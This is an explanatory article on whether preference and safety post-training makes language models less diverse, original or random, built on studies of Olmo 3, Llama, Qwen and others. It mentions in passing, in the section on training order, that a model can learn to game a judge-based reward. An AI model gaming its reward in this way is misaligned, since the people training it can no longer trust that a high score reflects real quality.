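# Does safety and preference training make language models less original, surprising or funny?

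## How chatbots are made from base models, and how originality is measured

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it to predict what comes next in a very large body of writing, which produces a base model. A base model can carry on a news story or a recipe, but it answers questions unreliably and will continue a harmful text about as readily as a harmless one. Developers therefore train it further before release to follow instructions, give answers that people rate highly and decline some requests. This stage is called post-training. Researchers often call the result an aligned model, though the term doesn't guarantee anything about the model's values. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on aligned models. Many studies find that the answers of aligned models are more alike than those of base models. Whether aligned models are also less original or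 funny is a separate question, and answering it requires knowing how the training works and what the usual measures count.

Sameness matters because so many people now write with chatbots. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) analysed more than 880,000 texts. It tracked month by month how much writing complexity varied among Reddit stories, local news articles and computer-science abstracts. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022 the variance declined in all three, although the abstracts had been converging before then, and in the news articles the amount of AI-written text did not predict the decline. The paper's experiment provides firmer evidence. Three chatbots polished 2,000 human texts written before ChatGPT, and the meaning barely changed, while the variance in complexity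 fell by 21 to 50% in the headline results (it rose in one combination of model and prompt). According to USC Dornsife, the lead author's college, other studies have found that individuals often produce more ideas with a chatbot, but groups produce fewer and less creative ones. Sourati and colleagues compared human drafts with chatbot rewrites, not a base model with its aligned version, so their results don't show how much of the narrowing comes from post-training.

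### From scores to words

A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It scores every possible next token for how well it fits. *Large Language Models for Cyber Security* (2025) explains that the model then converts these scores into probabilities that sum to one. The program picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This is called sampling, and it is why the same prompt can produce different answers.

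*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) describes a language model as a tree. Each branch is a possible next token, each complete path is a text, and the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities along its path. Some paths correspond to the helpful assistant that users meet in a chat, while other paths contain refusals, other voices and gibberish. In this picture, post-training moves probability from some paths to others.

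Temperature (T) is a setting that users or developers choose when they run the model, after training has ended. The program divides each score by T before converting the scores to probabilities, which has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. The table below shows this for an invented case in which only four words can follow "The house at the end of the road was".

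| Next word | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 73% | 50% | 37% |
| dark | 18% | 25% | 26% |
| burning | 4.5% | 12.5% | 18.5% |
| singing | 4.5% | 12.5% | 18.5% |
| Entropy (bits) | 1.19 | 1.75 | 1.94 |
| Effective number of words | 2.3 | 3.4 | 3.8 |

Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread. Its formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, so at temperature 1 the four words contribute 0.5, 0.5, 0.375 and 0.375 bits. For four words, H ranges from 0 bits when one word is certain to 2 bits when all are equally likely. Raising 2 to the power H gives an effective number, the count of equally likely words that would be just as hard to predict.

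Temperature never changes the ranking of the words, so "singing" never becomes more likely than "empty" at any setting. If training has pushed a word's probability close to zero, a temperature high enough for the model to produce that word again will also make it produce a good deal of nonsense.

### What post-training does, stage by stage

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example because the institute released the training data and intermediate versions of the model. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) trained the base model on about six trillion tokens. Late in that process, they mixed in instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. The base model had therefore already been trained on some chatbot-like text, so comparing it with the finished chatbot may understate the effect of such text.

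Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first and uses prompts paired with example answers. Training raises the probability of each successive token in the example answer. This is still next-word prediction, but on a much narrower kind of text, and the model picks up the format and manner of whoever wrote the examples. Ettinger and colleagues used almost 2.3 million examples for the smaller reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think 7B. Many prompts came from people, but two other language models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, generated most of the answers.

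The next stage, preference tuning, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one labelled. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people supply the labels, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model then writes answers, and training makes those with high predicted scores more likely, usually with a penalty for moving the model far from its starting point. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) points out that who the raters are and how well they agree therefore becomes part of the record of how the model was made. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

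The preferences used in preference training can come from models rather than people. Olmo 3 Think learned from 200,000 pairs of answers, in which a large Qwen model wrote the preferred answer and a much smaller Qwen model wrote the rejected one. No person compared the two. Ettinger and colleagues had found that training Olmo to imitate more of the large model's answers made it worse, but that it could still learn from the contrast between those answers and bad ones. Human taste could have influenced this stage only indirectly, through the choice of prompts and the models that wrote the answers. This limits what we can learn from Olmo 3 about the influence of human raters.

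Safety training teaches a model to avoid harmful output. Its data include harmful requests paired with refusals, and prompts that try to trick the model into complying. Some developers may run it as a separate stage, but Olmo 3 mixes safety data into its other training stages. Safety prompts make up about 4% of the SFT examples for Think 7B and 6% of its DPO pairs. Olmo 3 therefore has no versions from just before and just after safety training to compare, and a drop in diversity between two stages does not by itself show that the safety data caused it.

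The last training stage for Olmo 3 is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses about 105,000 prompts, most of them with answers that can be checked automatically. For mathematics a program compares the result with a reference solution, for code it runs tests, and for instructions such as a word limit it checks each constraint. An ingenious proof therefore earns the same reward as a routine one. Ordinary chat can't be checked this way, so another language model grades those answers between 0 and 1. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and the training signal for each answer is its reward minus the group's average. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one gets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25, and training makes the correct ones more likely. If all eight are correct, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing from that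 group.

Developers do not all follow this order. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe an Amazon recipe that starts with SFT, continues with six rounds of reinforcement learning, mostly with checkable or rule-based rewards, and ends with RLHF. They reason that a model can learn to game a soft reward, such as a judge's opinion, so it should train against one as briefly as possible. A finding that "the second stage" reduces diversity in one company's model may therefore not apply to another's.

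### Diversity, originality, surprise and humour

Diversity, originality, surprise and funniness can vary separately, but discussions of post-training often conflate them. Diversity is how much a set of answers differ from one another, such as sixteen stories written in response to the same request. Originality is a property of a single work and depends on what other people have already written. Surprise depends on what a reader expects at a given moment. A model's own probabilities can roughly stand in for those expectations, and surprise is then measured as −log₂ p. In the table, at temperature 1, "singing" carries 3 bits of surprise and "empty" carries 1. Funniness is an audience's response, which people ultimately have to report.

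A model that always told the same new and very good joke would have no diversity, but each user who heard it once would have heard something original and funny. A model that recited a different famous poem every time would be diverse but wholly unoriginal. A random word at the end of a joke is about as surprising as a punchline can be, but it is rarely funny.

Measurements also show that a model can lose variety while its individual answers score better. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled sixteen stories per prompt from versions of Olmo 3. The base model produced the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories and the finished chatbots about 2.6. Yet the judge, a language model called GPT-4.1 mini, preferred the chatbots' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Because it may favor the kind of writing chatbots produce,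 the figure is weaker evidence of what human readers prefer.

Researchers usually define creativity as novelty plus value, where value can mean solving a problem or moving a reader. Random text is novel but lacks value. If a program gave every token the same probability, entropy would be at its maximum and almost any page it printed would be new, but nobody would want to read it. In *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) list four necessary conditions for creativity in stories: novelty, typicality, cohesion and coherence. Typicality matters because a story has to resemble other stories enough for a reader to recognize it as one. When they raised the temperature, novelty rose only weakly and incoherence rose more clearly, so randomness alone seems to be a poor way to produce creative writing.

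### The main measures

The simplest measure of diversity in wording is the number of distinct n-grams (runs of n words) in a set of answers divided by the total number of n-grams. For example, the answers "a red fox", "a red fox", "a grey owl" and "a grey owl" contain eight two-word runs, four of them distinct, so the ratio is 0.5. Longer texts repeat more n-grams and score lower for that reason alone, so Karouzos and colleagues use a corrected version that divides the distinct count by the number expected from random draws of the same length.

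Counting words does not detect paraphrases. "The doctor was late" and "the physician arrived behind schedule" mean nearly the same thing but share almost no words. To compare meaning, researchers use a separate model to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers. Embeddings of texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. The cosine distance is 1 minus that value, and the mean pairwise cosine distance is the average distance over every pair of answers.

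A study can reach opposite results depending on whether it measures variety in wording or in meaning. On story prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that the reasoning model Olmo 3 Think used more varied wording than the base model (the corrected n-gram score rose from 0.23 to 0.80) but told stories that were more similar in meaning (the mean cosine distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20).

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, took a different measure from ecology, where researchers express biodiversity as an effective number of species. To compute the Vendi score for n answers, one fills an n × n table with the similarity of every pair, divides all entries by n and finds the table's eigenvalues. These are numbers that show, roughly, how much weight each independent direction of variation carries. They sum to one, so they have an entropy just as word probabilities do, and the score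 is the exponential of that entropy:

Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

Identical answers give 1 and n unrelated answers give n.

Suppose the embedding treats the two foxes and two owls from before as entirely unrelated animals. Of the six possible pairs, two are identical (distance 0) and four are unrelated (distance 1), so the mean distance is 4/6, or 0.67. For the Vendi score, the similarity table has two blocks of ones, with zeros elsewhere. After division by 4, its eigenvalues are ½, ½, 0 and 0, so their entropy is ln 2 and the score is 2, the number of distinct ideas among the four answers. Four unrelated answers have six distances of 1 and four eigenvalues of ¼, which gives a mean distance of 1 and a Vendi score of 4.

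The number of ideas and the Vendi score both doubled between the two cases, but the mean distance rose by only half. Friedman and Dieng point out that the mean distance becomes less sensitive as diversity grows. In a very large sample split evenly among m unrelated ideas, it is about 1 − 1/m, so going from 8 ideas to 16 raises it only from 0.88 to 0.94. The Vendi score is also lower when answers are unevenly split among ideas. If 90 of 100 answers are one joke and 10 are another, the score is 1.38, compared with 2 for an even split. This makes it useful for detecting mode collapse, in which a model's answers concentrate on one or a few typical ones.

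All three measures describe a set of answers, but none measures whether any answer is good. Friedman and Dieng advise pairing theirs with a separate measure of quality, since a hundred unrelated strings of nonsense could score close to 100. The choice of embedding also matters because it determines what counts as similar. With an embedding that mainly captures topic, two very different jokes about a doctor may count as near-duplicates. Sampling settings affect the scores too. Karouzos and colleagues ran every model at temperature 0.6 for a fair comparison, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0. The base model would probably have looked even more diverse at 1.0.

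## How much output diversity aligned models lose

Karouzos and colleagues found a drop in distinct stories in only one family of models, Olmo 3. Other researchers have run the same kind of test on other models, giving a base model and its aligned version the same prompt many times and counting the different answers. The reported losses range from almost none of the distinct answers to about two-thirds. Some of that range reflects real differences between models, but the counting methods also differ, and at least one of the large losses shrinks considerably when the model can write longer answers.

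### Base models and their aligned versions

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, tested the base and aligned versions of Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions. Each version answered every question ten times at temperature 1. On average, the base model's ten answers fell into 9.26 groups of similar answers, and the aligned model's into 3.58. The aligned model's answers all fell into a single group on 28.5% of the questions, compared with 1% for the base model. Liu was studying how to detect errors. A common test of a model's uncertainty is to ask it the same question several times and see whether the answers agree, but this fails if the model repeats the same wrong answer every time.

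Liu cut each answer into overlapping pairs of characters and put two answers in the same group if the pairs they shared made up at least 40% of the distinct pairs in the two combined. ("Cat" and "cart" share one pair, "ca", out of four, which is 25%.) This compares spelling, so paraphrases can easily count as different answers. The number of groups also depends on answer length. The comparison of 9.26 with 3.58 used answers capped at 40 tokens, or about 27 words. On the first 50 questions, increasing the cap to 200 tokens raised the aligned model's number of groups from 3.02 to 8.30. Liu attributes part of that rise to the measure itself, because its similarity scores fall as texts get longer.

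The aligned model looks more repetitive when its answers are grouped by meaning instead of spelling. Across all 790 TruthfulQA questions, the share whose answers all fell into one group was 40% by spelling and 79% by embedding, since many answers made the same point in different words. But Liu's comparisons between models all use spelling, so they don't show how far the base model's 9.26 would fall if paraphrases counted as one answer. The embedding counts also depend heavily on the similarity threshold. For 50 questions answered by another model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, the share with one group dropped from 78% to 14% when Liu raised the threshold from 0.85 to 0.90. Two embeddings also barely agreed on which questions had more groups (the correlation was 0.03). Liu interprets this as robustness, because both embeddings found a lot of repetition overall. It seems at least as likely that neither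 is reliable for a single question.

Two other model families lost much less diversity in Liu's test. Zephyr, which Hugging Face built on Mistral-7B, produced 8.01 groups, compared with 9.28 for the base model. Tulu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama-3.1-8B, produced 9.31, compared with 9.46 for its base model, a difference that could be due to chance. Post-training evidently doesn't always cause a large loss. However, the measure counted nearly every answer here as different, so it may have missed some repetition, and Tulu 3 could be repeating its ideas in new words.

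Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, used a measure based more on meaning and found a large loss of diversity. In a preliminary experiment, they ran Llama-3-8B and its aligned version, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on open-ended requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They sampled ten answers per prompt and sorted them with a classifier that Zhang, Diddee and colleagues built for *NoveltyBench* (2025). Two answers count as different only if a person who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story retold with new character names counts as the same story. Zhang and colleagues labelled 1,100 pairs by hand, trained the classifier on 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 100, where it agreed with the human labels 79% of the time (the appendix of *NoveltyBench* gives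 71%).

By this count, the base model produced 8.13 distinct answers in ten and the aligned model 2.58. A reward model scored the base model's answers 1.28 on average and the aligned model's 7.62. Wang and colleagues summarize this as 3.15 times the diversity for the base model and 5.95 times the quality for the aligned model. The quality ratio shouldn't be taken literally, since an answer that scores 6 isn't twice as good as one that scores 3. But they followed NoveltyBench's protocol, in which scores run from 1 to 10, so the base model's average was apparently close to the lowest possible.

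| Base model → aligned version | Prompts | Distinct answers in ten, base | Distinct answers in ten, aligned | Measure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B → Qwen3-14B Instruct | 200 TruthfulQA questions | 9.26 | 3.58 | Spelling | Liu |
| Mistral-7B → Zephyr | 200 TruthfulQA questions | 9.28 | 8.01 | Spelling | Liu |
| Llama-3.1-8B → Tulu 3 | 200 TruthfulQA questions | 9.46 | 9.31 | Spelling | Liu |
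| Llama-3-8B → Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Open-ended WildChat requests | 8.13 | 2.58 | Classifier trained on human labels | Wang and colleagues |

### Variety that comes from mistakes

A base model's ten answers to a question can differ because they contain different ideas or because they contain different errors. On factual questions, much of the variety is probably of little use. One of Liu's examples asks what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. An aligned model replied ten times that they pass harmlessly through the body, which is what a user would want. If a base model gives nine substantively different answers to such a question, most of them must be wrong or irrelevant. Liu read samples of the base model's answers and judged them meaningful rather than random text, but this doesn't rule out that many were false.

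The base model's very low reward scores suggest that many of its replies to open-ended requests were also failures, even though such requests have no single right answer. A base model may respond to a request for a poem with three more requests for poems, since lists of requests exist on the internet. Diversity measures can count each such failure as a new answer.

*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) measures "effective semantic diversity", which is the diversity among only those answers that pass a quality threshold. On open-ended tasks that need no human judge, preference-tuned models, especially those trained with reinforcement learning, were less diverse by the usual measures. When only answers above the quality threshold counted, the same models were more diverse than base models and models with supervised fine-tuning alone.

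An invented example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a base model writes ten answers, nine of them distinct but only two of them good, while an aligned model writes ten good answers that contain four distinct ideas. The base model produces more distinct answers but fewer distinct good ones. The comparison also depends on how many answers are generated. If a fifth of the base model's answers are good and those all differ, a hundred attempts yield twenty good ideas, while an aligned model that has only four ideas still yields four. Someone who can easily and reliably discard failures might therefore prefer the base model, but an ordinary user who reads one or two replies would not.

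The filter works best where a program can check the answers. With stories or jokes, the quality threshold is a matter of taste, and a judge with conventional taste would discard some of the most original work along with the failures. So the objection is strong against treating a base model's raw count as a count of usable ideas, but it doesn't settle how much good creative writing is lost in post-training.

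Length complicates the count in another way. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, found that one longer answer from an aligned model can cover what several short answers from a base model did. Suppose ten people ask where to go on holiday, and a base model names a different town to each while an aligned model gives everyone the same list of ten. The base model has given ten distinct answers and the aligned model only one, but each user of the aligned model has heard of more towns. This is a good defence of the aligned model when people want advice or information. It doesn't help much with fiction, because a short story can't be a list of ten possible stories. Even in the holiday example, all ten people will go to the same town if they each pick the first one on the list.

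### Closed models compared with people

The developers of the strongest models rarely release the base versions, so all the direct comparisons above use open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Liu notes that nobody has confirmed the result for closed models like GPT. Researchers can still give a closed model the same prompt repeatedly and compare its answers with those of people or other models. This measures how repetitive the finished model is, but not how much of the repetition came from post-training.

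Zhang and colleagues tested twenty aligned models on NoveltyBench, a set of 1,100 prompts. They took 1,000 of the prompts from WildChat and wrote the other 100. Each model answered each prompt ten times at temperature 1. Of those ten answers, an average of 2.88 were distinct for GPT-4o and 1.76 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Several much smaller models gave more distinct answers.

| Model | Distinct answers in ten | Utility |
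|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

The utility score in the last column combines novelty with quality. It imagines a user who reads one answer and then asks for another with probability p, which Zhang and colleagues set to 0.8. An answer that repeats an earlier one earns nothing, and a new one earns its quality score uᵢ, on a scale from 1 to 10, weighted by the chance that the user gets that far:

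Utility = (1 − p)/(1 − pᵏ) × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ · newᵢ · uᵢ

Here k is the number of answers, and newᵢ is 1 if answer i is new and 0 if it isn't. Ten different answers that each score 8 give a utility of 8, but ten versions of one such answer give only 1.8, because the nine repeats add nothing for this user.

The smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, gave the most distinct answers of all twenty models, but its utility (second column) was lower than GPT-4o's, so many of those answers must have been poor. Poor answers can't fully explain the variety of small models, though, because Gemma 2 2B gave nearly twice as many distinct answers as its 27-billion-parameter relative and also had the highest utility in the test. (The reward model that scored quality was built on Gemma 2, which may have raised its score.) Smaller models tended to be more diverse, but GPT-4o was slightly more diverse than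 GPT-4o mini, and the largest Llama was more diverse than the 70-billion-parameter one.

For a human baseline, eight of the researchers answered the 100 prompts the team had written. When asked to name a Fields Medal winner, the eight people named seven different mathematicians, while GPT-4o named Maryam Mirzakhani in four of its five answers. When asked for the best car to get in 2023, the people suggested eight different cars, while GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid all five times. The people's names for a dappled-gray filly included Jumpy, Oolong and Greg. GPT-4o suggested Silver Mist three times, and Luna Cascade and Luna Mist once each.

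Zhang and colleagues expect their baseline to understate human diversity, because all eight people worked or studied at the same institution. But the eight also knew they were setting a standard for diversity, which may have encouraged answers like Oolong. Zhang and colleagues also point out that one person asked about cars ten times would probably give the same answer each time. Consistency is therefore not a fault in a chatbot if we think of it as one adviser. However, millions of people consult the same chatbot, so a population of human writers is the better comparison for judging the variety of what they collectively read.

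### The same answers from different models

Switching to another company's chatbot may not restore much variety. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended WildChat requests, and measured similarity as the cosine between embeddings. Within a single model, the average similarity between answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from companies in different countries, reached 0.81. Asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success.

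These similarities look striking because Jiang and colleagues compare them with pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this standard is much too easy. Two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a length and tone, so they would be similar even if the writers had nothing else in common. A fairer comparison is with pairs that answer the same request with different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". Using answers that Jiang and colleagues shared, Schaeffer and colleagues found that such pairs typically score 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of them score above 0.8, depending on how one judges whether two ideas differ.

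In the original paper, 61% of response pairs from the same request had a similarity above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase diversity. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. So the responses do repeat each other, but much of the apparent convergence comes from answering the same request. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes its comparison with unrelated requests as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline.

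The best-known example in the dispute is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted 1,250 answers and saw two clusters, one around rivers and a smaller one around weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new answers from fifteen models and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of them and weavers in 13.6%, alongside sculptors, pickpockets, glaciers and many rarer images. In the older answers that Jiang and colleagues shared, rivers appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. The answers therefore contained more than two kinds of metaphor, but most still used the same one. Time was also an unusually repetitive topic. Across the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, including love, travel and the Internet, the most common idea made up about 39% of answers.

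Some of the variety in those 750 answers came from the 132 that listed several metaphors instead of giving one. Five of the fifteen models produced most of these. Lake, Choi and Durrett described this behaviour, in which one response covers several possible answers. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85% used rivers, and the effective number of images was only 1.86.

Nobody yet knows how people would do on this task. People have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, so a group of human writers might often use the comparison too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out in a small pilot with paid online participants, but they suspected that a language model had written most of the submissions and did not use them as a baseline.

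Schaeffer and colleagues also provide one of the few results for models released in 2026. Their fifteen models included Claude Opus 4.6 and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, along with older models such as GPT-4o. They used a more recent model, Claude Fable 5, only to label answers. Answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805, about the level Jiang and colleagues had reported. Newer models apparently still repeat themselves, although the requests were all for metaphors and the average hides any differences between old and new models. None of the fifteen had a base version for comparison, so this study, like that of Jiang and colleagues, leaves open whether the sameness comes from pretraining data, post-training or models learning from one another's output.

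Jiang and colleagues examined one way training could reduce output diversity. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 judgements for each of 500 pairs, far more than the usual three or so. Raters often disagreed about which of two answers was better. Jiang and colleagues then compared the average human ratings with scores from reward models, language models acting as judges, and ordinary language models. The scores tracked the human averages less well when answers were similar in quality and when raters disagreed.

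Part of this drop is unavoidable. When people rate a set of answers about equally, the small differences between the average ratings are largely noise, which no scoring method can predict. The result is therefore weak evidence that reward models have a particular bias. A more persuasive concern is that when a reward model gives different scores to two answers people like equally, training favours the higher-scoring one. Jiang and colleagues argue for this effect but did not train a model to test it.

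### Earlier studies and the claim about debiasing

Two studies from 2024 helped to establish the idea that alignment costs diversity. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, asked whether models could stand in for a population of human test subjects. They created 150 simulated people, for instance by describing a different person in each prompt, and asked each one twice which colour goes with each of 199 words. Their measure compares how much a person's two answers differ with how much answers differ between people:

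d = average of |difference within a person − difference between people| / √2

If everyone answers at random, the two differences are about equal and d is near zero. d is large only if each person is fairly consistent and people disagree with each other. Unlike a count of distinct answers, d does not rise just because a model's answers are noisy.

Human subjects scored 15.82, well above every model. On average, aligned models scored about 0.5 lower than their unaligned counterparts, a small but statistically clear gap. They also did worse on a second task, judging which animals or politicians are most alike. One pair of models based on Google's Gemma was a partial exception.

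Most of the counterparts, however, had already learned to follow instructions, so the study mainly measures the further effect of preference tuning. The only base model in the set, Llama 2, gave so many unusable answers that Murthy and colleagues left it out of the results for both tasks. This limits what the study can show about base models, and it illustrates why their variety is hard to measure.

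*Creativity Has Left the Chat* (Mohammadi, 2024) compared the base version of Llama-2-7B with its chat version. Each model continued the words "Grace Hopper was" 200 times. The average similarity between continuations was 0.16 for the base model and 0.35 for the chat model. Mohammadi presents this as a difference in meaning, but the measure (TF-IDF) is based on the words two texts share, with more weight given to rare ones. The test also used only one prompt, about a historical figure, and a model that sticks to the facts of her life will repeat itself.

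In another experiment, Mohammadi had each model invent 100 customers reviewing a coffee machine that connects to a smartwatch. The base model's customers covered all sixteen Myers-Briggs personality types and a wide range of nationalities. The chat model's customers covered only six types and three nationalities, nearly all were women, and all were aged 28 to 35. Their reviews were almost all very positive. Some of the base model's extra range was less useful, since it included customers under ten.

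In the paper, subtitled *The Price of Debiasing Language Models*, Mohammadi suggests that RLHF reduced creativity as it reduced bias and toxicity. The experiments can't show this, because the chat version of Llama 2 differs from the base version in more than its safety training. Meta trained the chat version on example conversations, then used RLHF with one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. Any of these steps could have narrowed the output. For example, the people who wrote the example answers may have had a uniform style, or the helpfulness raters may have liked cheerful reviews.

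Isolating the effect of debiasing would take at least two chat models made from the same base model, with the same examples and helpfulness training, only one of which was also trained against bias. Mohammadi had no such pair. The invented customers also don't look much like a product of debiasing, because the base model made about 80% of them men and the chat model made almost all of them women, which is a larger imbalance.

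## Surprise and originality in random choices, games and poems

A model's answers can look diverse simply because many of them are wrong. Requests for a random number avoid this problem, because every number in the range is an equally good answer. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, tested models on such requests, then on two games and a poetry contest. They compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four aligned versions, at both 8 and 70 billion parameters. One was Llama-Instruct, Meta's chat model. The others came from three points in the Tulu 3 training recipe: after SFT (Tulu-SFT), after DPO (Tulu-DPO) and after a final round of reinforcement learning (Tulu-Full).

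### Random numbers

West and Potts asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers. The base models picked the numbers fairly evenly, although 7 was their most common choice. The aligned models favoured 7 much more strongly, and Llama-Instruct picked it most of the time. By a standard measure, the aligned models were roughly ten or more times as far from equal frequencies as the base models. People asked for a random number also tend to say 7, so the habit may come from human text. The 70B models chose less evenly than the 8B ones.

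Raising the temperature didn't fix this. West and Potts raised it for the aligned 8B models until their next-token entropy was at least as high as the base model's, but the aligned models still chose numbers less evenly than the base model did. Much of the added randomness went into outputs that weren't numbers from 0 to 10.

When West and Potts asked for ten numbers at once, the aligned models spread their choices much more evenly, and three of the four 70B versions were more even than the base model. But they did it by avoiding repeats, as people do when they try to look random. Ten truly random draws from eleven numbers contain about 3.2 repeats on average, and only about one list in 650 has none. The most common number of repeats was three for the base models, as for a real random number generator, and zero for every aligned model. Lists without repeats are even but partly predictable,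 because anyone who has seen the first nine numbers can narrow the tenth down to two.

Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, confirmed the main result on many more models and without sampling. For each number in a range, Ansari calculated the probability that the model would give it as the whole answer. The distance from uniform is the share of probability that would have to move to make all the numbers equally likely. For numbers from 1 to 30, this distance rose after instruction tuning in all 15 pairs of base and aligned models. The smallest rise was from 0.145 to 0.260, for SmolLM2-1.7B. The largest was from 0.135 to 0.966, for Gemma 3 4B, whose aligned version gave 17 practically every time. The prompts differed (the base models saw two worked examples), but this alone seems unlikely to explain such large changes.

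When asked for a number from 1 to 10, aligned models most often chose 7 in 28 of Ansari's 33 tests, but no number was as common a top choice in larger ranges. The base model's top choice also did not predict the aligned model's. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B picked 17 most often, at 18%, while its aligned version picked 15 in 99% of cases. Most aligned models avoided round numbers, but base models did not. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model that picked 42 in 78% of requests for a number from 1 to 100 switched to a new favourite when told not to pick 42, choosing 37 in 52% of cases.

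How evenly a base model chooses random numbers depends on the prompt. Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, tried 100 different lead-ins, some playful and some formal. The numbers that base models chose most often changed a great deal with the lead-in, but the wording hardly mattered after fine-tuning. So a base model isn't a good random number generator either, because it has many different biases and the prompt determines which one appears.

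### Games that punish predictability

In some games a predictable player loses. If you always play rock in rock paper scissors, I can always play paper. The only safe strategy is to choose each move a third of the time, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. West and Potts had each model play 500 ten-round games against a program that could see the model's probabilities for its next move. The program always played whatever would beat the model's most likely move.

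Suppose a model is about to play rock with probability 50%, paper with 30% and scissors with 20%. If the program plays paper, the model loses 50% of the time, ties 30% and wins 20%, for a net score of −30. If the model played all three moves with equal probability, its net score would be 0.

In hide and seek, the model picks one of seven hiding places and the program searches the one the model is most likely to pick. If the model picks that place with probability p, its expected net score (wins minus losses, per round) is 1 − 2p. A model that hides at random has p = 1/7 and scores +71.4%. The program found the 70B base model in 24.5% of rounds, for a net score of +51.0%, and Llama-Instruct in 69%, for −38.0%.

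| Model | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B | Hide and seek, 8B | Hide and seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 0 | +71.4 | +71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | +33.8 | +51.0 |
| Tulu-SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | +6.2 |
| Tulu-DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu-Full | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

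The base model did best in every column, though it was far from random. Tulu-Full did badly, even though Tulu 3 had lost almost no diversity in Liu's count of answers by spelling, which suggests the count missed something. In rock paper scissors, the aligned models were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, as people are. The base models showed no consistent pattern of this kind.

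Ordinary opponents can't read a model's probabilities, so these scores are close to a worst case. West and Potts also found that models with higher scores on a popular set of benchmarks tended to do worse at these tasks, and they suggest there may be a trade-off. But they compared five versions of one model at each size, so the pattern may reflect little more than post-training raising benchmark scores and lowering randomness. West and Potts add that a model that plays such games badly may be safer in one respect, because mixed strategies are useful in competitive and possibly deceptive settings.

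Newer models that reason before they answer still make predictable choices. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six of them on matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. When both options were equally good, models trying to match nearly always chose whichever was listed first. Gemma 4 did so in all 1,440 replies, and Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash each did so in at least 348 of 360. Access to a random number generator helped the models follow probabilities Foster prescribed, but most still played the game in ways an opponent could exploit.

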